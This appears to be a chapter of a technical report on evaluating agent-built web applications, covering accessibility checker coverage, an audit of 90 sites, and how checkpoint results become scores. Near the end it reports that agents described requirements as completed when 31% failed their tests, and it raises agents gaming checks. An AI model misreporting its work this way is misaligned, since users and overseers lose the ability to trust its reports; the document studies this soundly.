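In 2021, Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* compiled nearly 300,000 issues from customers' first audits and found that automated tests had detected 57.38% of them. For *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), Mishra, Karthik and colleagues ran axe-core on saved pages from 11 scholarly websites that experts had already audited. The tool found 28 of the 78 cases the experts had reported, or 36%.

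| Criterion | Issues found automatically (Deque) | Expert-reported cases found by axe-core (Mishra and colleagues) | What is left for a person or an interactive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (1.4.3) | 83% | 1 of 5 | Text over images, exceptions |
| Non-text content (1.1.1) | 68% | 1 of 8 | Whether a description conveys what the image is for |
| Name, role, value (4.1.2) | 54% | 16 of 17 | Whether names and states stay correct during use |
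| Information and relationships (1.3.1) | 45% | 8 of 17 | Whether the code reflects the visible structure |
| Keyboard (2.1.1) | 2.5% | 0 of 8 | Whether every action works without a mouse |
| Focus order (2.4.3) | 0% | 0 of 7 | Whether the focus moves in a sensible order |

The overall figures differ partly because Deque counts every issue, while Mishra and colleagues count each criterion once per page. In Deque's count, a page with 40 low-contrast labels has 40 issues, and contrast made up 30% of the total. Deque's total also includes issues under criterion 4.1.1, on malformed code, which WCAG 2.2 has dropped. Without them, the share of issues found automatically falls to 53%.

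The best current estimate is that an automated report will show 36% of the accessibility criteria a page violates. This estimate is rough, since it comes from 78 cases on content-heavy sites. It may also be too high, because the experts had used axe for some of their own findings. Without those findings, axe-core found 28%.

Coverage looks even worse when measured by criterion. Fischer, Lundell and Gamalielsson (2025), in *Coverage of web accessibility guidelines provided by automated checking tools*, found that the tools they used covered one sixth of all WCAG criteria. A consultancy's breakdown, *Accessibility Scans Reliably Flag 13% of WCAG Criteria*, classes 7 of the 55 criteria at levels A and AA as reliably detectable by scans, 25 as partly detectable and 23 as undetectable. Roselli (2025), in *automated wcag testing is grrreat*, compared several tools with his own manual review and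 found almost seven and a half times as many issues as the best tool. This was only one practitioner's test, but it also suggests that automated coverage is low.

A rule-based checker is much better at showing that a page has faults than at showing that it has none. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, 28 of axe-core's 31 reports matched the experts' findings.

### An audit of 90 websites

Huq and colleagues used three such checkers in the most detailed audit so far of websites built by coding agents. They wrote requests for three projects: a catalogue of courses, the meal planner mentioned earlier and a travel journal with interactive charts. The requests described features but not how to implement them. They generated 30 websites per project, using three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) and four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max) at various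 levels of reasoning effort.

The audit of each website had four stages:

1. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 read the project's list of expected functions, explored the site and wrote a script for a user's journey through it. In the meal planner, the journey included creating a recipe, adding it to the plan and ticking off an item on the shopping list.
2. The script carried out the journey and took snapshots of the page at set points.
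3. Three checkers (axe-core, IBM Equal Access Accessibility Checker and QualWeb) examined the snapshots.
4. A program merged the three reports by page element.

The journeys expose parts of a site that an audit of the home page would miss, such as a recipe form that opens only on request. But the checkers examine a series of static snapshots, so the script may open a dialog without anyone testing whether a keyboard user can exit it.

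The same journeys also produced the functional score, the percentage of test cases passed. Two students repeated the tests by hand on nine sites, and a third reviewer resolved their 11 disagreements. The automated verdicts matched this consensus on 126 of 129 test cases, though high agreement is easy to reach when most cases pass.

### How the accessibility score works

Huq and colleagues combine two proportions:

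score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

Violation prevalence (VP) is the share of page elements with at least one detected violation. Criterion breadth (CB) is the number of different criteria violated, divided by the number the checkers cover. The study's averages imply that the three checkers together cover about 40 criteria.

Take a site with 400 elements, of which 56 have a violation, and suppose that the violations concern 4 of the 40 criteria:

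- VP = 56 / 400 = 0.14
- CB = 4 / 40 = 0.10
- score = 100 × (1 − 0.24 / 2) = 88

The site scores 88 even though one element in seven has a fault. The formula also ignores what each fault prevents users from doing. If the site's only violation were an unnamed button for saving a recipe, it would score 98.6, though a blind user might be unable to save anything. If every element had too little contrast but there were no other faults, the site would still score 49.

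Broad criteria also inflate the sites' scores. A checker may have a rule for only one narrow part of a criterion, but the formula counts the whole criterion as met if that rule finds no violations.

### High functional scores, faint text

None of the 90 sites was fully accessible. The mean accessibility score was 88.33, and sites averaged 80 faulty elements and 3.6 violated criteria. Functional scores were perfect for 80 of the 90 sites and did not indicate how accessible a site was.

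The table gives the number of sites in each project, out of 30, that violated the most common criteria.

| Criterion | Course catalogue | Meal planner | Travel journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Name, role, value | 16 | 30 | 12 |
| Information and relationships | 15 | 17 | 5 |
| Label in name | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| Language of page | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyboard | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Non-text content | 2 | 2 | 17 |

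All 90 sites failed on contrast. The average site had 63 elements with contrast faults, nearly four fifths of its faulty elements. The finding that no site was fully accessible is fairly secure, because one genuine contrast fault per site is enough to confirm it and a checker can usually calculate contrast exactly.

The number of faulty elements is a poorer guide to how much work they take to repair. Huq and colleagues suspect that many contrast faults came from a single colour setting for all the site's secondary text, so changing one value might correct dozens of elements. Deque argues that the volume of issues is the better measure of effort, but its example is missing field labels, which a developer usually has to add one at a time.

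The low counts for keyboard faults are the most doubtful, because axe-core found none of the eight keyboard cases in the study by Mishra and colleagues. In the course catalogue, 18 sites had scrollable areas that the keyboard couldn't reach, but a checker can recognise that pattern in the code. The zero for the travel journal means only that the checkers recognised no such pattern.

Scores depended on the model, with means ranging from 84.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.9 for Claude Sonnet 5. The harness and reasoning effort had no detectable effect. No agent ran an accessibility test on its own work, although accessibility came up in the readable reasoning summaries of 39 of 81 runs.

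### The same number from Lighthouse

Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) found nearly the same average accessibility score as Huq and colleagues but drew a much more favourable conclusion. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, they compared three code editors with built-in agents, each of which built five applications three times. They used Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, to give each front end a single accessibility score. The averages were 88.4 for GitHub Copilot, 87.87 for Cursor and 87.73 for Windsurf. They judged the front ends to be consistently of high quality based on these scores, though they noted weak contrast and missing labels as recurring faults. Huq and colleagues took their own average of 88.33 as evidence that agents don't reliably produce accessible sites.

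Both scales run to 100 but otherwise have little in common. According to Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse accessibility score*, Lighthouse computes a weighted average of pass-or-fail audits, with weights that reflect how seriously each fault affects users. A page with 50 buttons therefore fails the button-name audit, and loses the same number of points, whether one button is unnamed or all 50 are. Under the formula of Huq and colleagues, on a site with 400 elements and no other faults, one unnamed button would lower the score by 1.4 points and 50 would lower it by 7.5.

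Lighthouse also examines a page only in its state when the audit runs, so a single score doesn't cover forms and dialogs that weren't open. The score is weighted, which is an advantage over a plain count of elements. But the three editors differ by at most 0.67 points, which is much too little to rank them, while the averages for individual applications ranged from 79.7 to 91.7.

### Adding accessibility instructions

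Huq and colleagues also tested whether agents could receive accessibility instructions automatically. They used Skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task matches their description. They chose two of the most widely copied accessibility Skills on GitHub, a general one for auditing a site and a specialised one with three contrast-checking scripts. They edited the descriptions so that agents would apply the Skills after building a site, without a prompt from the user. They repeated 24 of the earlier combinations of project, harness, model and effort with each Skill.

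| Mean of 24 sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Functional score | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |

The general Skill raised the accessibility score by 4.07 points but lowered the functional score by 19.01. The meal planner had the largest drop, from 93.1% to 62.5% of functional tests passed. A planner that fails more than a third of its tests is hardly an improvement for disabled users, even if its contrast is better. The contrast Skill raised accessibility by a similar amount and lowered the functional score by only 3.17 points. Neither Skill produced a fully accessible site.

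Some of the change could be due to chance. When Huq and colleagues built sites three times with identical settings, the best and worst functional scores differed by 7.4 points on average. But a mean fall of 19 points across 24 pairs is too large for chance alone to explain. A likely cause is that agents broke features while making late repairs to sites that already worked.

Some repairs also created new accessibility faults. Agents gave controls longer hidden names that left out the visible wording. In one catalogue that an agent built without any Skill, a button displays "EpochHistory, in context", but its hidden name is "Go to course catalog". Someone using voice control would say the words on the screen, and the software might find no control with that name.

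### Three blind testers

To compare the checkers' findings with people's experience, Huq and colleagues recruited three blind testers through a mailing list for blind and visually impaired professionals. Each tested the same six sites, two versions of each of three projects. One version was built without a Skill and the other with the general Skill. Both versions of a project otherwise used the same settings, which the researchers picked at random from those in the top quarter of accessibility scores for that project.

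| Project | Faulty elements, no Skill | Criteria violated, no Skill | Issues reported by testers 1, 2 and 3, no Skill | Issues reported, general Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 2 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

The automated counts did not track the number of issues testers reported. Without a Skill, the travel journal had the most faulty elements but the fewest reported issues (7), while the meal planner had fewer faulty elements and 22 reported issues. The number of violated criteria did not track the reports any better, since it was highest for the catalogue.

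This isn't surprising, because the methods count different things. Most of the faults the checkers found across the study concerned contrast, which doesn't affect someone who listens to a page through a screen reader. The planner also has many forms, so the testers had more controls to operate. A tester might count a fault that affects 20 elements as a single issue, and a confusing sequence of steps might not violate any criterion. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) cites research by Power and colleagues in which WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems blind users encountered.

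With the general Skill, the number of reported issues fell in five of the nine comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in one. If the Skill had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least five of the six changes would be falls about 11% of the time. That calculation assumes the comparisons were independent, but the same three people made all of them. The testers also used both versions of each project, so practice on one could have made the other easier.

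Tests of six sites by three people are enough to show that sites with high accessibility scores can still contain barriers for some blind people, but not how common the barriers are or whether the score predicts them, because only three projects can be compared and each used a different harness and model. The testers' counts of barriers on one site ranged from 5 to 10. The testers came from a mailing list for blind professionals, so they may also be more skilled with computers than most blind users. None of them had low vision, although people with low vision would be the ones to notice the fault that all 90 sites shared.

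### Checkers that operate the page

*InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the limits of static checkers with a system that interacts with the page while testing it. The system covers ten criteria that often require manual testing, including keyboard use, focus order and error messages, but not contrast. For each criterion, it finds the elements that might be at fault and uses rules to decide the clear cases. A language model decides the rest, following a written rubric and using tools to gather more evidence.

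The 46 tools include ones that press Tab through the page, submit a form with invalid data, or record what a simulated screen reader would announce. The model can also view elements in greyscale to test whether the page conveys information by colour alone. The page fails if, for example, its markers for "paid" and "overdue" look the same in greyscale.

Zhong and colleagues developed the system on 682 small test cases. W3C had published 223 of them, and a coding agent generated the other 459, which people then reviewed. The table starts with GenA11y, an earlier checker that gives a language model static information about the page, and shows what each addition contributed. Recall is the share of real faults that a checker finds.

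| System | Recall | Share of reported faults that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GenA11y | 31.0% | 39.2% |
| With new rubrics | 64.2% | 31.1% |
| With new rubrics and fixed rules | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Full system, with interactive tools | 76.4% | 9.4% |

The rubrics account for most of the gain in recall. The interactive tools mainly cut false alarms, and their effect on recall, 6.8 points overall, was not statistically significant. Static checkers therefore seem to miss many faults both because they lack precise criteria and because they can't interact with the page.

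The system's developers had these 682 cases available when they wrote the rubrics and tools, so its results on real pages are better evidence. Experts and researchers labelled 197 elements from 54 saved pages of sites such as Amazon and the BBC. InterA11y found 79.0% of the faults, and 93.1% of its reports were correct. The best existing language-model checker found 44.4%. Browser Use, the browser agent that tests applications in Vibe Code Bench, found 36.0% even with the same rubrics, and about a quarter of its reports were false. A browser agent that can test whether features work evidently still needs special tools to audit accessibility.

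InterA11y did worse than its average on keyboard use and focus, the area where static checkers are weakest. It found only 52.7% of those faults, but nearly all the faults in image descriptions and link text. Mishra and colleagues' agents did better on keyboard use, finding 7 of 8 cases, though they only had to identify the right page and criterion, not the element at fault. They found 86% of all the expert-reported cases, compared with 36% for axe-core, but only 56% of their reports matched the experts' findings. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real faults that the experts left out.

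Fliti and colleagues focused on criteria that depend on interaction. They tested their system on 19 tasks on public websites, such as searching for a national park and moving through the results by keyboard. A general browser agent found none of the failures that people had identified. Their system found some, but only 41.4% of the failures it reported were real, so a developer would have to check every report by hand.

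## Turning checkpoint results into a score

Huq and colleagues' accessibility formula can give a high score to a site that some people can't use. Every checkpoint suite has a version of this problem, because someone has to choose how to turn passes and failures into a result.

The shopping list passes 8 of its 10 checkpoints and fails on field names and contrast. Its result depends heavily on the rule:

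| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |
| Equal weight per category | (5/5 + 1/3 + 2/2) / 3 | 0.78 |
| Partial credit with a completion bonus | 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% threshold | 0.80 is less than 0.90 | Fail |
| Strict success | 2 checkpoints failed | Fail |

### What each rule assumes

A plain average weights every checkpoint equally and lets strengths in one area offset faults in another. This suits a developer who plans to keep working on the page and wants a rough idea of how much is left. But a fully accessible page that couldn't delete items or save the list would also score 0.80.

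Weighting the categories equally treats features, accessibility and control behaviour as equally important to users, however many checkpoints each category has. This keeps a large category from outweighing a small one, but it weights individual checkpoints oddly. Each of the five functional checkpoints is worth 1/15 of the score and each of the two control checkpoints 1/6, so adding an item twice on a double click would lower the score 2.5 times as much as losing the whole list on reloading.

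The completion bonus comes from *The Agent Company*, the simulated software firm of Xu and colleagues:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × C

C is 1 if every checkpoint passes and 0 otherwise. The formula is based on the assumption that a finished task is worth far more than a nearly finished one. If the shopping list passed nine of its ten checkpoints, it would score 0.45, and passing the tenth would add 0.55.

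Combining two measures makes the score hard to interpret, because very different results can produce the same score. The best agent in that study, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points on average, and only about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish, so most of its failures weren't near misses. An agent that earned 79% of the points on every task but finished none of them would also have scored about 39%.

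A 90% threshold makes sense only if users will put up with a few faults, whichever they are. A shopping list that failed only checkpoint 5 would pass, even though it would lose its contents every time the page reloaded. The threshold's strictness also depends on the number of checkpoints. It allows two failures out of 20 but none out of nine, where it is the same as strict success. Vibe Code Bench dropped its 90% threshold in November 2026.

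Strict success makes sense when the user needs every checkpoint to pass, as with a payment form. It is harsher for the shopping list, where a page with two faults gets the same result as one that doesn't load.

### Weights and critical failures

Weights can correct some of this. If the tester counted the unnamed field three times, for example, the shopping list would earn 8 points out of 12, or 0.67.

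Even without explicit weights, a plain average gives more weight to features that the author splits into more checkpoints. If one checkpoint covers ticking items and another covers unticking them, that feature counts twice as much as a feature with one checkpoint.

In any weighted average, enough small successes can outweigh a critical failure. Some evaluators therefore add a condition that the agent must meet regardless of its other successes. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated working days in which an agent has to carry out routine duties and a project shared between departments. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

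The equivalent for a generated application would be showing one customer's orders to another, or charging a card twice. Test suites built from requested features can easily miss these failures, because nobody specifies that they must not happen. The evaluator has to write separate checkpoints for them and decide in advance that one failure is enough to reject the application.

Which checkpoint is critical depends on the user. It is probably the one about reloading for a sighted shopper, but it may be the one about field names for a blind shopper.

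### Dependent checkpoints

If the "Add" button on the shopping list page stops working, the page's score falls from 8 out of 10 to 0. Seven of the eight checkpoints it used to pass involve adding an item or doing something with one. The eighth tests whether the page refuses blank items, but it starts with milk on the list, which the tester can no longer add. The page was already failing the other two checkpoints.

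This doesn't affect strict success, since the page fails either way. When results are averaged, the usual remedy is to start each test from a prepared state. Zhang and colleagues do this with the scenarios in their game interface, and *EvoWeb* does it by putting the necessary records into the user's request, so that the application contains them from the start. A tester can then check deletion even if adding is broken.

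However, preparing the data changes the score from a measure of how many features a user can reach to a measure of how many work. A working delete button is of little use to someone who can't add anything, so the score without prepared data is closer to the user's experience. The score with prepared data is more useful for comparing agents, because a single early mistake doesn't hide whether the other features work.

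### Missing results

Some checkpoints produce no result. For example, the tester's software might not be able to click twice fast enough to run checkpoint 10. The shopping list then scores 7/10 if the missing result counts as a failure, 7/9 if the tester leaves it out, and 8/10 if it counts as a pass.

Benchmarks differ in how they score attempts that run too long and checks that don't apply. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents inside a game engine, counts any attempt that takes longer than 300 seconds as a failure. Zhang and colleagues leave out checks that return "not applicable", which can let a broken game avoid a failed check. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) gives an example from the game *tap-tap-shots*, where the check of the in-game economy becomes "not applicable" if the game reports that its shop can't load.

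*SWE-bench Science* (2026) measures, among other things, the share of previously passing tests that still pass after the agent's repair. If no tests passed before the repair, the share is set to 1. This is reasonable, since the agent broke nothing, but it raises the average by including tasks that had no passing tests to break.

A sensible rule for gaps in the results would depend on whether the agent or the test environment caused them. If an agent runs out of time before delivering, most customers would call that a failure. But *Playfulness as Feedback* reports that two of its example games failed checks in their first evaluation because the browser was slow to start. Both games passed every required check after the test environment was corrected. Runs lost in this way should be repeated, and a published score should state how many there were.

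### Many passes, few finished tasks

The same agent can look competent or nearly useless depending on whether it is scored by an average or by strict success. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) puts coding agents into a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and gives them 101 assignments, each in a different real project. The agent starts with a short handover note and must gather the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions and change the software. Hidden tests then evaluate the result.

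The two leading models passed most of the tests that the original software failed, but they completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of these tests and completed 8 assignments, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one. The assignments are large, and their reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code on average, so there are many ways to fail at least one test.

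In a further experiment, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received all the requirements at the start. Their pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed the same number of assignments as before. Strict success missed this large improvement, although a customer who had ordered all 101 assignments would have received no more finished work.

Results on payment software show a similar gap. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that coding agents averaged 78.1% on a benchmark by the payments company Stripe, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

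Much of the gap between the pass rate for single checkpoints and the pass rate for whole tasks comes from multiplying probabilities. If a task has n checkpoints and each passes independently with probability p, the chance that they all pass is p^n. When p is 90%, that chance is 59% for five checkpoints, 35% for ten and 12% for 20.

Real failures aren't independent, though, as results from the game benchmark of Zhang and colleagues show. Its 47 games have 534 browser checks of required mechanics, or about 11.4 per game. The best-scoring model passed 93.2% of all browser checks on average. If it passed the required ones at the same rate and failures were independent, about 45% of its games (0.932^11.4) would pass them all. In fact, 55.3% were strict successes, even though those games also had to pass the source and start-up checks.

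The difference is clearer for a weaker model. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 86.7% of the required checks. At that rate, the expected share of games without a failure is 20%, but 38.3% were strict successes. Without tools, it passed 65.3% of the checks, which lowers the expected share to below 1%, but 7 of 47 games (15%) succeeded. Games with fewer checks than average raise the expected share somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the 15%.

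Failures cluster in certain games because some games are harder than others and one fault can make several dependent checks fail. Two agents with the same average can therefore have quite different numbers of strict successes, depending on whether their faults are concentrated in a few applications or spread over all of them. *Recursive Game Creator* (2026), a harness for building games, averaged 93.4% on browser checks with GPT-6 Astra, slightly above the best result of Zhang and colleagues, but had 25 strict successes, one fewer than theirs.

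### An application that grows over ten requests

So far the user has made only one request, but many users make more, and the scoring rule then also has to account for what happens after a disappointing result. *EvoWeb* covers 32 web applications, each with a sequence of ten requests. The first request comes from WebGen-Bench, and the other nine add features adapted from real websites. The agent always continues from its own earlier code and receives no test results between requests.

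After each of the nine later requests, a browser agent runs five tests:

- three tests of the new feature
- one integration test, which normally combines the new feature with an earlier one that it depends on
- one test repeated from an earlier request

One application is a page for sharing a collection of links. Its sixth request is for a way to pin links to the top of their group and move them up or down. A new-feature test unpins a link and checks that it returns to its old position. The integration test moves a link in the editing view and checks that the preview follows the new order. The repeated test covers a feature from an earlier request, checking that a scheduled link is visible when it should be.

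A repeated test can fail because the agent broke a feature or because the feature never worked. Of the repeated tests that had passed the first time, 94.8% passed again. Of those that had failed, 21% passed later, presumably because the agent repaired the fault while working on something else.

### How Grade works

Each test scores 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a partial pass and 0 for a failure. A request's accuracy is the mean score of its tests. *EvoWeb*'s main measure, Grade, averages over users with different tolerance for faults, from those who abandon the application at the first imperfect result to those who carry on through all ten requests however bad the results are. A plain average of accuracy over the ten requests would assume that every user is of the most tolerant kind.

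Suppose each user has a minimum standard, t, between 0 and 1, and keeps making requests only while every result so far has an accuracy of at least t. Grade then follows in four steps:

1. A user reaches request r only if the lowest accuracy among the earlier requests is at least t. Call this lowest accuracy m(r − 1), and let m(0) be 1, because everyone makes the first request.
2. If users' standards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of users who reach request r is m(r − 1).
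3. Those users get a result with accuracy a(r), and the ones who have left get nothing. On average, the request is therefore worth a(r) × m(r − 1).
4. Grade is the mean of these values over all R requests:

Grade = [a(1) × m(0) + a(2) × m(1) + … + a(R) × m(R − 1)] / R

In this example, the shopping list is the first of three requests and has an accuracy of 0.8. The user then asks for items to be grouped by supermarket aisle, and three of five tests pass. Finally, the user asks for a running total of prices, and all five tests pass.

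| Request | Accuracy | Lowest earlier accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the list | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Group items by aisle | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Show a running total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The contributions add up to 1.88, so Grade is 1.88 / 3, or 0.63. The plain mean of the three accuracies is 0.80. For a user who insists on perfection and leaves after the first request, the score is 0.8 / 3, or 0.27.

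The formula gives early results much more weight than later ones. If an agent gets half marks on the first of ten requests and full marks on the rest, its Grade is 0.50. If the half marks come on the last request instead, its Grade is 0.95, although the mean accuracy is 0.95 in both cases. That may be too severe, since a user whose next nine requests worked perfectly might well forgive a poor start. A mistake by the browser agent also affects the Grade more on an early request than on one near the end. The even spread of standards is a convention too, because nobody has measured when real users give up.

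### Results for 14 models and an audit by people

The table gives seven of the 14 models. The last column is the score for a user who leaves after the first imperfect result.

| Model | Grade | Mean accuracy | Score for the strictest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.897 | 0.208 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.684 | 0.854 | 0.164 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.848 | 0.133 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.859 | 0.132 |
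| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 0.503 | 0.774 | 0.173 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.673 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.162 | 0.474 | 0.046 |

Claude Fable 5 leads in every column, though its lead over Kimi K3 in Grade is too small to mean much. Mean accuracy and Grade rank the models in nearly the same order, with no model moving more than two places. The order changes more for the strictest user, shown in the last column, where Qwen3.8 is second despite being ninth by Grade.

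That second place is probably not very informative. A score of 0.173 over ten requests is less than two requests' worth of credit, so the last column depends mostly on the first one or two requests. Qwen3.8 also ran the benchmark only once.

Integration tests were the hardest. For eight models, the researchers calculated Grade separately for each kind of test, and the averages were 0.58 for repeated tests, 0.55 for new features and 0.51 for integration. All eight models followed this order. In Haiku 4.5's applications, for example, each page often kept its own copy of the data, so a record added on one page never appeared on another. A suite that tested each feature alone could miss this fault.

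To check the browser agent, people judged 300 of its test runs, 100 of each kind, without seeing its verdicts. Their verdicts matched the agent's exactly on 87.7% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.72. The agent was better at recognising working features than broken ones. It gave a full pass to 204 of the 212 runs that people passed (96%), but failed only 48 of the 62 that people failed (77%). Each run had only one human label, so the audit didn't measure how often two people would disagree.

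The audit also supports the finding about integration. The browser agent scored integration tests about 0.05 too high on average and showed no clear bias on the other two kinds. In this sample, it gave new-feature and integration tests the same mean score, 0.770, while people gave them 0.775 and 0.720. A more accurate tester would probably have found a larger difference between new-feature and integration scores.

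A Grade means little without the name of the model that tested the software, but the ranking of coding models is fairly stable. When the researchers re-evaluated the same runs with three other models as the browser agent, the average Grade of eight coding models fell from 0.579 to as low as 0.457. Each of the three reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of coding models.

### Partial credit in tasks that take hours

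The same choice of scoring rule comes up outside software building. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks in which an agent operates a computer, and the median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must follow a written guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank records and react to a message that arrives partway through.

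The first version of the benchmark scored each task as a pass or a failure, which was adequate for tasks of about two minutes. In a task of an hour or more, pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and one that misses only a final verification. The new version therefore averages 27.25 checkpoints per task and gives partial credit. It tests the final state of the computer, so the agent can do the work in any order.

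| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Partial credit is most useful in the lower half of this table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nine tasks and MiniMax M3 completed five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between their partial scores, 41.5% and 22.3%, is much less likely to be due to chance. No model in the researchers' comparison by task length completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes, so strict scoring can't rank the models on those tasks.

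Among the highest-scoring models, partial credit hides a difference in task completion that may matter. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that using more computation raises partial credit but not completion. Its figures fit the opposite conclusion at least as well. Claude Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much output as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was only 5 points higher, while its completion rate was nearly 8 points higher. Because these are different models, neither conclusion is well established.

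### Credit for work that nobody did

Partial credit is only meaningful if passing a checkpoint takes some progress. An empty page has no unnamed fields or faint text, so it would score 0.20 by passing checkpoints 6 and 7 of the shopping list if they were read literally. Those are the two that the finished page fails.

*SWE-Residual* (2026), which studies whether one agent can finish another's incomplete work, faces the same problem. Many of its tests confirm that existing features still work, so some pass before any agent has written any code. The pass rate therefore reflects the condition of the software rather than the share of the work completed. Counting only the tests that failed at the start, as SWE-CoWork does, avoids this problem.

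For a newly built application, the evaluator can run the suite on an empty page. Any checkpoint that passes needs another condition, such as requiring the page to have at least one field.

### Which score to report

Partial credit gives the developers of a weak agent a score they can work to improve. In SWE-Residual, 88 of 165 unfinished states (53%) from one benchmark had only one to three failing tests. All of them score zero under strict success. A programmer taking over might finish some of them quickly, although the number of failing tests doesn't show how long the repairs would take.

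An average is also less sensitive to test errors than strict success is. Suppose a tester wrongly fails 1% of sound checkpoints at random. A perfect application still averages 99%, but its chance of passing all 27 checkpoints is 0.99^27, or 76%, so strict success would reject about a quarter of perfect applications. Because this chance falls as the number of checkpoints grows, strict success rates from suites of different lengths can't be compared directly.

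The argument for strict success is that a user who can't read code may be unable to find or repair the failures in an application that passes 93% of its checkpoints. The user can't rely on the agent's own account either. Xuan reports that in SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that agents described as completed failed their tests.

Strict success on the required checkpoints is therefore the better headline figure for people who order software and use it as delivered, provided that the evaluator has kept optional requests out of the required set, as Zhang and colleagues do with their lowest-priority checks. The average is more useful to people who are developing agents or comparing weak ones. Evaluators can publish both figures without running more tests, along with the number of checkpoints and a list of the ones that failed. The shopping list would then be reported as a failure with 8 of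 10 checkpoints passed, and its developer would know to name the fields and darken the text before release.

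## Faults that checks miss, sound work they reject, and agents that game them

The shopping list's score of 8 out of 10 is only as reliable as the ten checkpoints behind it. A suite can wrongly pass faulty work (a false acceptance) or wrongly fail sound work (a false rejection).

Checkpoint 5 can cause a false acceptance. The user wanted to come back and find the list unchanged, but the tester only reloads the page. A page that keeps its list only while the browser tab is open would pass, even though the list could be gone when the user opens it in the supermarket. Checkpoint 9 can cause a false rejection because it fails a page that greys out "Add" instead of showing a message.

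The likelihood that an application that passes is sound depends on both of the suite's error rates and on how often the agent produces sound applications. Suppose a suite rejects 5% of sound applications and accepts 45% of faulty ones. If half of an agent's applications are sound, 47.5 sound and 22.5 faulty ones out of every 100 will pass, so about a third of the accepted applications are faulty. If 90% are sound, 85.5 sound and 4.5 faulty ones will pass, so only 5% of the accepted applications are faulty.

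A tester needs software of known quality to measure these errors. Running the suite on a reference implementation shows whether the suite accepts at least one correct design. To measure false acceptances, the tester can make mutants, which are copies of working software with one deliberate fault each. One mutant of the shopping list might lose its items when the tab closes. If the mutant passes every checkpoint that the original passed, it has survived, and the tester knows what kind of checkpoint to add.

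### Mutants of 165 applications

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to measure how well coding agents write test suites. An agent that builds something new has no existing suite, so it has to work out its own tests from the specification.

The benchmark has 165 open-source command-line programs, such as text processors and build tools. Each comes with the working original, a reference test suite and a specification, typically over 5,000 words long. The researchers produced the mutants in three steps:

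1. A coding agent wrote a draft specification from the reference tests, so that it covered every behaviour they test.
2. Other agents picked up one reference test each and altered the original program to break the requirement behind that test.
3. An agent refined the most promising mutants so that fewer unrelated tests failed. The researchers discarded any mutant that still passed its intended test or failed more than 20% of the others.

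Each program has an average of 74 mutants. Of these, 73% fail exactly one test in a reference suite that typically has 679.

The agents received only the specification and had to write a complete test suite. Egashira and colleagues first ran each suite on the original program and ignored any test it failed, since such a test would reject correct work. They then counted the mutants that failed at least one remaining test. The reference suite catches every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible. They also had the same models build each program from its specification and graded the results with the reference tests.

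| Model | Mutants caught by its suites | Its tests that pass on the original | Reference tests passed by its own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
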